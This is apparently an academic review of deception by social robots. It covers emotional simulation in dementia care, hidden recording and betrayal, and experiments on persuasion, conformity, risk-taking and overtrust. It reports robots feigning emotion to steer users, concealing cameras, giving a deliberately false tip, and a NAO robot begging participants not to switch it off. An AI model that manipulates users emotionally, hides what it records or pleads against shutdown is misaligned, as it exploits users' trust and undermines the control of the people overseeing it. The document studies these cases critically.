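Only the anxiety, among these harms, has direct evidence. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants. In one study, a person with dementia screamed and went looking for a robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. In another, some people thought a robot cat was meowing because it wanted something, and became distressed when they couldn't provide it. These are individual cases, and the same literature reports many more people who became calmer, more cheerful or less lonely. But the evidence for these benefits is not very strong either, because only nine of the 26 studies measured such changes quantitatively, and several of those found no statistically significant improvement. The review did not report fewer family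 visits or lost friendships, so those harms remain conjectures.

### Behaviour as the only evidence

Danaher replies that Turkle and Sparrow are in no position to say that the robot lacks the feeling. His ethical behaviourism is a claim about the evidence for feelings, and he leaves open what feelings are. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for someone, that person is entitled to believe that it does, and perhaps ought to.

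Danaher's main argument comes from the philosophical problem of other minds. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only judge by what he says and does. She has good reason to believe him if his behaviour fits his words, and to doubt him if it doesn't. She can't check the feeling itself. Danaher thinks it is unfair to demand that robots pass a check that nobody can carry out on people.

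Danaher does not accept living tissue as a reason to treat people and dogs differently from robots that behave the same way. He imagines a robot whose whimpering is as consistent as a dog's, and says that taking only the dog seriously would be "an unjustifiable fealty to biology". Requiring a brain raises the same objection if the brain must consist of neurons. If a brain can be anything that does the same job, a robot could have one.

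Danaher then considers people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like other adults. Nobody who saw such a person's brain scan would decide that their affection was fake. He next asks us to imagine someone who looks and acts like an ordinary adult but turns out to have no brain tissue at all. He concedes that this may be impossible, but he can't see why we should dismiss such a person's feelings just because of what we found inside their head.

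Users can still be wrong about a robot. Danaher requires its behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but a user could ask it what colour their shirt is, or watch whether its gaze follows them around the room. A robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against its user's interests on others may be a false friend. The user can discover this by observing more of its behaviour, without checking whether it lacks inner feelings.

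One objection is that we know how the robot came to act as if it feels. Sparrow also uses the problem of other minds, but to defend animals. He argues that anyone who doubts a dog's feelings because they can't be verified should doubt other people's too. He doesn't extend this argument to robots because their designers built them to imitate animals, so in his view AIBO has only "sophisticated mechanisms for imitating emotional states".

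Sparrow offers this only as an observation, but it seems the best answer to Danaher. A whimper is evidence of pain because pain is usually the best explanation for it. If an engineer programmed a robot to whimper because owners find it endearing, that explains the whimper, which is then much weaker evidence of pain. By contrast, nobody built the person without brain tissue to seem loving. They were born to human parents and grew up among other people, so feelings remain the best explanation for what they do. The example may show that we shouldn't require a brain before attributing feelings, but it doesn't show that we should ignore where the behaviour came from.

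Danaher could reply that evolution, like a manufacturer, favours signals that work. A baby's cry exists because it gets the baby fed, and the baby really is hungry, so a useful signal can be sincere. But with a baby we have other reasons to think the signal is sincere, including the baby's likeness to ourselves, and with a robot we have only the signal. The problem gets worse when a language model supplies the words. The model has learned from human writing, in which people often comfort one another, so it will produce comforting words whether or not it feels anything. Turkle is sure that it doesn't, and wrote in a newspaper article quoted by MIT News that machines "feel nothing of the human loss or love we describe to them". The model's training can't prove her right, but it is a good reason not to treat the words as evidence against her.

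Danaher also argues from caution that when we are unsure to whom we owe duties, we should include too many beings rather than too few. That rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to kick a robot, but poor for a lonely man deciding whether a robot will stand by him, because he is the one harmed if he is wrong.

Even if Danaher is right, most robots that people have met would not pass his test. AIBO could wag its tail, but it couldn't do most of what a devoted dog does. Danaher would call its affection incomplete rather than false, but an owner who took the tail-wagging for a dog's devotion would still be mistaken. A person with dementia is unlikely to make the further checks that would correct this mistake.

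### Emotion without belief

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, defend social robots in a different way. They claim that a user doesn't need to think the robot may have feelings, and they make no such claim about the robot themselves.

A friend who lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental" is telling you to go gently and watch how it reacts. He doesn't think power tools have moods. Similarly, people whose car breaks down at a bad moment say that it did it on purpose. According to Damiano and Dumouchel, they are no longer simply using the car but having to deal with it, and people talk about things they have to deal with in the language they use for people.

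Damiano and Dumouchel trace Turkle's view to Descartes, for whom an emotion is a private event inside a person and its expression is genuine only if it matches that event. On this view, a robot's smile must be false because the robot has no inner emotion for it to match. Damiano and Dumouchel prefer a tradition they trace to Hobbes, in which emotional expressions help people coordinate with each other. Your frown changes how I feel and what I am about to do, my reaction changes how you feel, and so on. Some roboticists build what they call an affective loop on this pattern, in which the robot displays an emotion, the user responds, and the robot reacts to the response. The user's reactions are immediate and don't depend on any theory about what is happening inside the robot.

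Turkle would agree about the immediacy, since she says that robots press our "Darwinian buttons". She regards this as a trick, while Damiano and Dumouchel think social life between people works the same way. They also object that she condemns a robot that helps autistic children with social skills as the same kind of fraud as a sex robot with a "rape option". The important difference between the two, they argue, has nothing to do with faked emotion.

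They are surely right that a response doesn't require a belief, since Edsinger's reaction to Domo is hard to explain otherwise. But they concede that such responses will often lead people to form beliefs, which may be false. So their argument shows that a robot can engage someone's emotions without deceiving her, but not how often this happens.

Danaher, who sides with them against Turkle, raises a different objection. He thinks they come close to saying that an emotional cue is genuine if it helps the two parties coordinate, whereas he holds that a person who credits a robot with a feeling can be right or wrong about it. Usefulness does seem the wrong test. When a care robot says it will be sad if a patient skips her pill, and she then takes it, the two have coordinated very well, but that doesn't make the sadness any more genuine.

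If the response does bypass belief, a well-informed user could, like the patient with the pill, still do what the robot's designers want. Wang and colleagues point out that many robots in dementia care have large eyes, round faces and baby-like or pet-like sounds, and suggest that the urge to look after such a creature might override what a person knows about it.

### What users believe

The dementia studies contain clear examples of both belief and make-believe. When Hiro, a robot baby, cried, one woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched its crotch and tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Someone else who heard it cry said, "I can't breastfeed him." Three women in one care home each adopted the same robot cat on the same day, believing it was their own. Another person felt sorry for a cat while knowing it was a robot, remarking that the poor thing had two broken legs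 and adding, "Good job it's not real!"

Other people wavered over whether a robot was alive. One person in a Swedish study recognised a robot cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others, depending partly on its purring and breathing. Care staff in another study said that most residents knew their robot pets weren't alive but often changed their minds when the pets moved. One patient told Paro that he loved it while pointing out where its batteries were.

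Wang and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive judgements from slower reasoning that can correct them. Almost anyone may briefly feel that the robot is alive. This feeling becomes a false belief when slower reasoning doesn't correct it, which is more likely with dementia and may vary from day to day. Wang and colleagues consider the deception worrying only when people don't know that they are suspending disbelief, not when they choose to play along.

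The distinction is useful, but the studies weren't designed to draw it. Most of their findings come from carers and researchers who watched the participants, and someone who watches a woman rock a robot can't easily tell whether she thinks it is a baby. So there is no good estimate of how many of the 558 people held a false belief. The robot also wasn't always the cause of such beliefs. Thirteen of the studies described how staff talked about the robot during sessions, and in five of them staff kept up the illusion, for instance by telling participants that Paro was saying hello. None of the 26 studies reported telling participants afterwards what the robot was.

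van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied older people without dementia. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed data from 14, aged 61 to 90. Each had eight short sessions over four weeks in which a Pepper robot talked about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds, with a researcher prompting it from out of sight. Ten people met an emotional Pepper for half the sessions and a neutral one for the other half, in varying order. The emotional version spoke higher and faster, raised its chin and made larger gestures when "happy", and did the opposite when "sad". The other four people met only the neutral version.

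The team inferred deception from questionnaires about trust, enjoyment, and how intelligent or humanlike the robot seemed, among other things. They didn't ask participants during the trial whether Pepper had feelings. The group that met both versions rated Pepper as more of a social presence than the group that met only the neutral one (p = 0.046), and the team takes this as a sign that some deception may have occurred. The evidence is weak. There were 13 scales, and if they were independent and none had really differed, the chance that at least one would look significant would be roughly even. The ten people who met both versions also didn't rate the emotional one differently from the neutral one on any scale. And someone can feel that a robot is a social presence without believing that it is happy.

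In interviews at the end, the researchers defined emotional deception for the participants and asked whether Pepper had engaged in it. Three of the 14 said yes, and all three thought it acceptable, because otherwise the robot would have been too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had always thought of it as a machine or a tool. Only two participants became highly attached to Pepper, and both were among the three who called it deceptive. They seem to have grown fond of it while recognising that its emotions were simulated, as Damiano and Dumouchel would expect.

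These participants were at fairly low risk of being deceived, since 13 of the 14 had a partner and said they weren't lonely, and lectures on the Colossus of Rhodes gave Pepper few chances to seem devoted. The interview question was also flawed, because someone who had been deceived would presumably believe Pepper's feelings were real and so say it wasn't deceptive. Asking what people expected of the robot, such as whether it would notice if they stopped coming, would have been more informative.

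## Robots that conceal what they record or whose interests they serve

A home robot could turn its eyes away from its user while a hidden camera keeps recording. Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, use this example to show how a humanlike gesture can conceal an ability that people don't have. When a person looks away, someone nearby can get changed or type in a password without being seen. The same assumption about a robot can be badly wrong, because its eyes may have nothing to do with its cameras.

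Deleting the video every night would solve only part of the problem. Kaminski and colleagues expect home robots to cause problems with "boundary management" and social relationships as well as data privacy. People manage boundaries when they shut a door or lower their voice, and they can do this properly only if they know who is watching or listening. The user of the robot with averted eyes has lost control over those boundaries even if nobody ever looks at the video.

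Kaminski and colleagues propose five design principles, including "honest anthropomorphism". Two members of the team, Rueben and Smart (2016), had already defined transparency as agreement between what a robot expresses and what is going on inside it. By this definition, a robot's gesture of averting its eyes would be transparent if the robot also stopped recording.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

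*Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) developed the opposite idea, "dishonest anthropomorphism", into a taxonomy of misleading humanlike cues and the harms they can cause. As Danaher explains their reasoning, humanlike features automatically lead people to expect human behaviour and abilities. A robot that can see in infrared breaks those expectations without looking any different. People who don't know about the ability can't protect themselves against it, and a malicious company could exploit this to watch or manipulate them.

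Leong and Selinger's category includes both faked and concealed abilities. Danaher keeps them apart because he thinks only concealment is usually a serious wrong. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, replies that the two can't be separated so neatly, because faking one thing means concealing another. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that holds its chin as if pondering a question conceals that it could have answered at once.

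Danaher's definition of hidden state deception requires the robot to conceal something it has, so the first example, a lack of empathy, doesn't qualify. The second example, the pondering robot, does qualify because it hides a real ability, but it is hard to see much harm in that. Sætra's objection therefore shows that concealment alone doesn't make a case serious. The hidden camera is worse than the pretended pondering because somebody can use it against the person it films.

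### What betrayal adds

Danaher first judges the robot with averted eyes by the purpose of its recording. A company that wants marketing data could hardly claim to serve the greater good. A government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might have a better claim, though it would still face the usual objections to surveillance. But he thinks this test is too lenient for social robots, because concealment by a companion can also be a betrayal.

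A stranger who films a woman through her window has wronged her but hasn't betrayed her, because she never trusted him. Danaher takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A sale is a typical thin relation, with a limited purpose and few duties beyond the contract. Thick relations, such as family and friendship, carry duties of loyalty. Shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging form the "glue", in Margalit's metaphor, that holds them together. Betrayal dissolves the glue by giving someone good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. The owner who finds the camera after two years has lost some privacy, and she also has to reconsider the evenings she spent talking to the robot.

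Margalit says that a typical betrayal involves a third party, such as the lover in an affair. In the robot's case the third party would be whoever receives the recording.

Danaher gives two reasons for thinking that people can have thick relations with robots. Manufacturers sell some robots as friends or carers, and he argues that they shouldn't escape the duties of those roles just because the product is a machine. Robots can also build thick relations themselves by sharing moments with people, laughing with them and helping them. A robot that makes coffee in a café would normally have only a thin relation with its customers.

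Danaher argues that if the relation is thick, the robot must be loyal to its user, and other moral considerations can't easily override this duty. The manufacturer can't excuse a hidden camera by saying that the robot is loyal to the company, because it is the user who shares a history with the robot. Danaher accepts some awkward consequences. A loyal robot might have to deceive outsiders, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something. A robot that lives with several people could owe loyalty to all of them, and those duties might conflict.

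Some experiments suggest that people expect robots to be more utilitarian than humans, which might mean people don't expect loyalty from robots. Danaher answers that those experiments used trolley dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and didn't involve companions. In any case, the experiments measured what people expect, while he is arguing about what they are entitled to.

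He also says we can explain the special wrong of robot betrayal only if a robot's affection isn't itself a deception, because if the whole relationship is fake, there is nothing to betray.

Betrayal doesn't seem to require real love. A woman whose fiancé turns out to be a swindler with a false name has surely been betrayed. Danaher's description of betrayal allows for this, since he says that betrayers often send false signals to convince someone that a relation is thick. Betrayal does require trust that somebody has invited, and a lonely owner's trust in her robot can be real whatever is going on inside it. So someone who agrees with Turkle that simulated love is never love can still accept most of what Danaher says about hidden cameras.

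### The machine or its maker

In *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov wrote laws for robots that acted on their own. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about an early draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, argues that this picture overlooks a more deliberate kind of deception, in which the robot is a projection of its manufacturer into people's homes. The column gives the hypothetical example of robots made by Facebook.

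Sætra similarly holds that a robot can't own its actions, so some human is always responsible for them, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who puts the robot to use. He compares a robot to an elaborate costume that its designer wears to a masquerade. In his view, people are responsible even for actions nobody could have predicted, since somebody chose to build an unpredictable machine. Danaher, by contrast, thinks a sophisticated robot might learn to deceive as a means to some goal of its own, though he expects the motive will often come from the people who made it.

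These views are hard to combine. If only people can be responsible, the robot hasn't betrayed anyone. Danaher calls the manufacturer an outsider to the thick relation, and outsiders don't normally betray people either, so the user would have suffered a betrayal that nobody committed.

The best solution is to treat a company as owing a duty of loyalty when it sells a machine as a friend and profits from the trust that follows. The law already has a model for this in fiduciary duties, such as those a lawyer owes to a client or a trustee to a beneficiary. A company can owe such duties without having feelings, and nobody has to decide whether a robot can be a friend. Danaher thinks this approach could work well in some cases. His reservations are that these duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relations, and that relying on them alone would ignore the good that might come from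 closer relations with robots. The second reservation seems weak, because a legal protection doesn't stop anyone from growing fond of a robot.

### Affection in one direction

A robot can also conceal a commercial motive without recording anything. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz argues that people can become attached to robots that feel nothing for them in return. In his example, a hacker takes control of a personal robot and uses its relationship with its owner to trick her into buying products. Empathy and guilt sometimes stop people from exploiting a friend this way, but the robot most likely wouldn't feel either.

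The hacker makes the example more dramatic but less worrying, since everyone agrees that hacking is wrong. A manufacturer could have the robot recommend its partners' products from the start, without breaking in, and the owner would have no obvious way to tell a recommendation from an advertisement. A company that charges by the month also gains if the robot looks hurt whenever its owner wants to switch it off.

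Scheutz suggests building robots that can have feelings about themselves and others. Even if engineers knew how to do that, it would give little protection in his own example, because a hacker who controls the robot could presumably disable its guilt. The people behind the robot can already feel guilty, but they never have to face the owner. Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast, whose work Rosero and colleagues discuss, argue that people in power often cause harm through intermediaries because this weakens the social pressure to behave well. They found a similar effect with artificial agents. Students who received harsh feedback while studying for an exam blamed a pre-programmed agent less than an avatar they believed a person was controlling live from another room.

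Scheutz says that social robots might "completely destroy human societies" by exploiting emotions that evolved between creatures who could return them. His example of a misled shopper is far too weak to support that claim. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), a later paper he co-wrote, is more measured. It treats one-way bonds, deception and subconscious influence as the more severe risks of attachment, and recommends rethinking relationships with robots so that people can keep the benefits.

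### Strangers behind the camera

In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported on images recorded by Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners while iRobot was testing new software on them in people's homes. The images showed young children and people on the toilet. Contract workers labelled them as training data for future software, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. According to Rosero and colleagues, iRobot confirmed that the people shown had agreed to the recording in their user licence agreements.

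The households apparently didn't realize how many people would see what their Roombas recorded. They had signed an agreement, but they probably didn't picture a stranger labelling a photograph of them in the bathroom. A Roomba has no face, so this wasn't the kind of dishonest anthropomorphism in which a robot averts its eyes. A robot with a friendly face could make the problem worse, since people may relax in front of it more than they would in front of a camera on a tripod.

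The humanoid NEO raises the question more directly, because a remote operator may be controlling it. A buyer who knows about the operator isn't deceived about that, but she may not be able to tell when somebody is looking through the robot's cameras, and her guests may not know that an operator exists. NEO's gaze is also a different kind of signal from an autonomous robot's, since a person may be watching the room through it.

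### How people judge a hidden camera

Of the three stories in the survey experiment by Rosero and colleagues, the one about a robot that secretly records drew by far the strongest disapproval. In it, Alex books a house through a home-sharing app, then reads about a string of robberies nearby but can't cancel under the booking rules. A robot housekeeper cleans the house every day and shows no sign of being able to do anything else, but it films the whole time, including while Alex is there.

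When the researchers asked whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, 117 of the 161 readers said yes, 12 said no and 32 weren't sure. They also asked readers how they would justify it:

| Story | Common justifications | Said it had no justification |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lies to Maria about her dead husband | Preventing harm (64), sparing her feelings (34) | 10 |
| Housekeeping robot secretly films guests | Security (23), checking its cleaning (15) | 58 |
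| Shop robot complains of pain | Bonding with colleagues (44), research (1) | 38 |

The robberies in the story gave readers a reason to excuse the camera, and 23 of them cited it. Without the robberies, readers might have offered even fewer justifications.

Readers also differed on who was responsible. Most blamed the owner or manager of the property for the recording, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The paper's abstract attributes the deception mainly to "the designers", which doesn't fit those numbers. For the lie to Maria, 36 readers named a programmer or developer, and four named her family or whoever had provided the robot. For the expression of pain, 21 named the programmer or creator, and 17 named Anita, the colleague helping to carry a couch, or other co-workers.

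Among people who described the robot as merely programmed, 62% of those who read the story about pain and 43% of those who read the story about Maria still didn't call anyone else deceptive. People apparently find it easier to blame someone other than the robot when that person has an obvious use for the deception, as a landlord has for a hidden camera. Public disapproval may therefore not keep manufacturers honest, because their motives will often be harder to see than a landlord's.

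The story gives little reason to accept Rosero and colleagues' suggestion that readers may have experienced the recording as a betrayal in Danaher's sense, because Alex has only just met the robot. On Danaher's account this is a thin relation, yet the story drew the harshest judgment of the three. The simplest explanation is that people hate being filmed in secret, and they might have been just as angry about a camera hidden in a smoke alarm. A fourth story with such a camera would have tested whether the robot made any difference, and a fifth with a robot that had lived with Alex for years would have tested the idea of betrayal.

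### Trust in robots and trust in people

Sætra is more concerned with what many such deceptions might do to society. He argues that people normally start out expecting others to be truthful, and that cooperation depends on this expectation. Robots could weaken it in two ways. Someone whom a robot has deceived will be slower to trust next time. Over a much longer period, if robots exploit people who respond strongly to social cues, evolution might favour people who respond less.

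The evolutionary argument is hard to take seriously as a practical concern, because deception by robots would have to affect how many children people have over many generations. Learning is much more plausible, but Sætra doesn't show what people would learn. He cites "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games in which a player begins by cooperating and then punishes the other player for any betrayal. Someone whom a robot has cheated might distrust that robot, its manufacturer, all robots, or other people as well, and only the last would damage what Sætra calls the culture of trust. He expects the distrust to spread to people but says that this needs research.

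*Scammed By Robots*, a 2025 experiment by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, tested whether distrust of one robot spreads to robots in general. Forty-eight people, mostly in their early twenties, played ten rounds of "Find the Lady" on a tablet, betting chocolate coins on which of three cards was the ace. Two robots that looked like desk lamps sat at the table, operated by a researcher outside the room. The "Dealer" appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The "Advisor" recommended a card by pressing one of three buttons with a small plastic arm, and bobbed up and down when the participant won.

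For half the participants, the Advisor was right every time. For the other half, it was right for nine rounds and wrong in the tenth, which was double or nothing, so they lost everything they had won. The two lamps then turned towards each other and celebrated.

In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 people who lost talked about the robots' intentions, and 16 of those 18 thought the robots had conspired against them. One said the Advisor "kind of back-stabbed me". The losers also expressed more negative attitudes to robots in general than the other group on all three parts of a standard questionnaire. The gap was large, about one standard deviation, on the two parts about interacting with robots and their influence on society. Of the 20 losers who discussed robots in general in the interviews, 15 were negative about them, compared with one of 22 in the other group.

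Remarkably, two lamps provoked this without speaking. But the experiment can't show that deception was the cause, because everyone who received a false tip also lost their winnings and watched the robots celebrate. A robot that makes an honest mistake might have a similar effect. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* describes a study in *Science Robotics* in which people reacted to a sociable robot's errors with something resembling social betrayal. To separate deception from error, Heimann Saadon and colleagues would have needed a group in which the Advisor gave the same wrong tip and then drooped in disappointment.

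Part of the gap may also come from the winners. One of them said the game might make them trust robots a little more, and a robot that is right ten times out of ten makes robots look good. The team had balanced the groups a few days earlier using a different attitude questionnaire, so they could not compare attitudes before and after on the same scale to see which group's had changed. Participants answered straight after the game, when the losers were probably still annoyed, and the team accepts that the effect may be temporary.

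Some of the evidence that the losers saw a conspiracy is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The losers placed the two robots closer together on a diagram of relationships and rated the Advisor as less warm, and the paper reports p = .05 for both results. But the t values were 1.9 and 1.8, and a two-sided test with 46 degrees of freedom requires about 2.01 for p = .05. The interviews are better evidence.

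The Turkish ice cream robot also tricked people, and they enjoyed it, although they trusted it less. It always handed over the cone in the end. The Advisor, by contrast, seemed to be on the participant's side until the last round made it look as though it had been working for the Dealer all along. If this apparent betrayal is what angered people, a companion robot that turns out to serve an advertiser could damage the reputation of robots more than one that plays tricks.

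None of this shows that people who distrust robots will also distrust each other. Heimann Saadon and colleagues cite one experiment in which two robots left participants out of a ball-tossing game. Afterwards, the participants complied more with another person, apparently because they wanted to belong. So an encounter with robots can affect how people behave towards each other, but in this case it made them more accommodating, and being left out of a game is different from being deceived.

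## How far robots have changed what people do in experiments

A robot that secretly serves an advertiser threatens its owner's interests only if it can change what the owner does. Researchers have tested robots that beg, give orders, all give the same wrong answer, encourage gambling and lead people out of a smoky building. In the best-known of these experiments, from 2016 to 2021, the robots mostly followed scripts, and a hidden experimenter sometimes chose the next line.

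### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with a NAO robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta, while an experimenter in another room picked its scripted replies. The robot was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and polite but focused on the task with the others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. NAO begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

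Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead to be left on, 13 left it on and 30 still tried to switch it off. Only one of the 42 who heard no plea left it on. Those who tried to switch off the pleading robot hesitated for ten seconds on average, against just under five when the robot made no plea. Friendly conversation beforehand made no significant difference to the decision. People hesitated longer when the pleading robot had been businesslike until then (14 seconds) than when it had been chatty (six), perhaps because the plea surprised them more.

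Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. But they lost nothing by doing as it asked. Three said they simply had a free choice, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. The voice had also just told them that the experimenters needed time to save the data, which may have made leaving the robot alone seem safer. A comparison with a robot that calmly asked to stay on, without mentioning fear, would have shown how much of the effect came from the emotion rather than the request.

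People may follow a person's instructions even when a robot pleads with them not to. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck in which a talking, catlike robot begged for its life, but all the participants eventually turned it off at a scientist's insistence.

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, engineers in Toronto, tried milder emotional appeals. In their experiment with 200 people, a jar of jelly beans and two competing robots called Leia and Luke, emotional and logical appeals worked best, according to the University of Toronto. For the emotional appeal, the robot said it would be happy if the person did as it asked, or sad if they didn't. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that such remarks made people more likely to help, even though they recognised the robot had no such feelings.

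This is very similar to the case of the care robot that says it will be sad if a patient skips her pill. It supports the suspicion that the remark could influence even a patient who doesn't believe the robot can feel sad, though people may be harder to persuade about medicine than about jelly beans.

### A robot in charge

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that a robot in charge was less persuasive than a robot helper. They had expected the opposite, because people often do what a boss or a teacher tells them. Their 32 participants did hard memory and attention tasks, in which they gave an answer, heard a suggestion from a Pepper robot and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter and there was no human in the room. For the others, Saunderson ran the session and presented Pepper as a helper. According to Popular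 Science, the helper's success rate was around 60% with both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded about 45% of the women and 25% of the men.

In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Saunderson suggests that people don't yet see robots as legitimate authorities, or that an authoritative robot threatens their sense of autonomy. But participants may have been resisting a strange situation more than a robot with authority. Those who worked with the helper robot had met a human who introduced it. Those who worked with the authoritative robot walked in looking for a person, and Saunderson recalls that most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. With only 16 people in each group, the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

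Each participant did the tasks once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper taking money away for wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. If Pepper's suggestion felt safer than their own estimate, participants would follow it more readily for a reward. But according to the university's description, the rewards came first. If that was the order for everyone, participants may instead have followed Pepper less in the second round because they had become more confident in their own answers.

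### Three robots with the wrong answer

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published an experiment in which people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. A group of actors answered first and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, which participants went along with about a third of the time. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with three NAO robots in place of the actors. The experimenter sat in the same room and started the robots' script from a laptop. After answering, the robots occasionally looked at the participant.

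Sixty adults took part: 20 alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the robots. The actors made people less accurate, and 83% of the wrong answers in that group matched the actors' answers. The robots made no significant difference. Twenty people per group are too few to rule out a small effect, but they were enough to show the actors' influence, so any influence the robots had on adults was probably much weaker.

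Children aged seven to nine did sometimes go along with the robots. Of 43 pupils at a primary school, 21 did the task alone and 22 with the robots. Their scores were 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth. Of the wrong answers, 74% matched the robots', compared with about half expected by chance, since each set had two wrong lines to choose from. The robots probably weren't just a distraction, because the children did no worse on the trials where the robots answered correctly.

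The experiment didn't include a group of children tested with child actors instead of robots, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. So it can't show whether robots sway children as much as other children do. It also doesn't show whether the children believed the robots. In Asch's work, people who wrote their answers down privately tended to resist the group, which suggests that many of those who conform know the group is wrong. These children answered aloud, in front of an adult who had brought the robots to their school. Vollmer and colleagues accept that this adult's authority may have added to the robots' influence, but reply that robots in everyday use will also have owners behind them. That is a fair reply, especially if the owner is a company that sells to children.

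Results for adults conflict. Brandstetter and colleagues found no conformity to a group of four NAO robots, but *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites other work in which adults did conform to robots. The difficulty of the question may be one reason. When anyone can see which line matches, the only reason to agree with the robots is to win their approval, and adults may not care about that. When people are unsure, as in Saunderson and Nejat's memory tasks, a robot's answer is also useful information. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Brandstetter's robots failed to influence people even when the lines were hard to tell apart.

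### Encouragement to take risks

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) tested students with a computer game that psychologists often use to measure risk-taking. Each press of the space bar inflates a balloon and adds a penny to the player's winnings for that balloon. The player can bank the money at any time but loses it if the balloon bursts first. The team recruited 180 psychology students, mostly women, and analysed data from 179. A third of them played 30 balloons alone. Another third played beside a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then kept quiet. For the rest, Pepper also encouraged them with lines such as "Why did you stop pumping?" whenever they stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon. The robot followed a script with no human operator.

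The median student with the encouraging robot pumped 1.23 times as much as the median student playing alone, and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The quiet robot had no effect on risk-taking, although earlier research found that the mere presence of human peers can increase it.

The encouraged students also earned about 20% more, and the rules of the game explain why. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so it survived *n* pumps with probability (128 − *n*)/128. A player who always aims for *n* pumps can expect to win *n*(128 − *n*)/128 pence per balloon, which is highest at 64 pumps. Anyone who stopped before 50 would on average have gained by going further, so Pepper was giving them good advice. The experiment is evidence that a robot can get people to take more risks, but it did not test whether a robot can get them to take foolish ones, for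 example by urging them well past 64 pumps.

Students playing alone became more cautious after a balloon burst, while those encouraged by the robot didn't. Hanoch and colleagues conclude that the robot seemed to override people's direct experience. The bursts were random and the cautious players were already stopping too soon, so this effect is less worrying than it would be if a burst were a useful warning.

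The team's analysis also overstates how certain the increase in pumping is. It used a Poisson regression, which assumes that people's totals vary only as much as random counts would, but people vary widely in how they play this game. The team tested the difference in earnings with a more suitable method and still found it significant (p = 0.01), so the encouragement probably did change how people played.

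A later experiment with the same game, *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, compared a round without a robot to one in which a robot suggested when to inflate the balloon and when to collect. The 56 people in the analysis played differently with the robot (a moderate effect, d = 0.54). But the round with the robot came second, so practice might explain the change. Customising the robot made no significant difference to how far people inflated the balloons.

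### Following a robot in a fire

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its abilities warrant. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested it with artificial smoke and fire alarms. Participants first followed a robot in an ordinary task, then had to decide whether to follow its directions when the alarm went off. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just watched it guide poorly. With a group that small, the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

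One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, told CBS News that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than they do and never make mistakes. The team believed that participants saw the robot as an authority figure, whereas Saunderson and Nejat found that authority makes a robot less persuasive. Both could be true if people accept that a robot knows where the exits are but not that it can give them orders.

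The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the team considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Each of these would explain the result without overtrust. Comparing the robot with an ordinary illuminated arrow would also help, because people in a smoky corridor may follow anything that looks official. But some participants followed the robot even when it made mistakes during the emergency itself, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and politeness seems a poor explanation for that.

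A robot can also win back trust with words alone. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot that had made a mistake apologised, promised to do better or gave people extra reasons to trust it. All three could work if the robot used them when it next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. An apology doesn't make a robot's next directions more accurate, so a company could use this technique to restore trust in a robot that is no more reliable than before.

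People are less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in ordinary conversation. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes an experiment in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden researcher. They discussed how to survive on an island and how to rank works of art. Pepper's score for influencing their decisions fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after it interrupted them, made irrelevant comments and defended its opinions illogically. So mistakes can reduce a robot's influence a good deal, at least when people have time to think and are not in an emergency.

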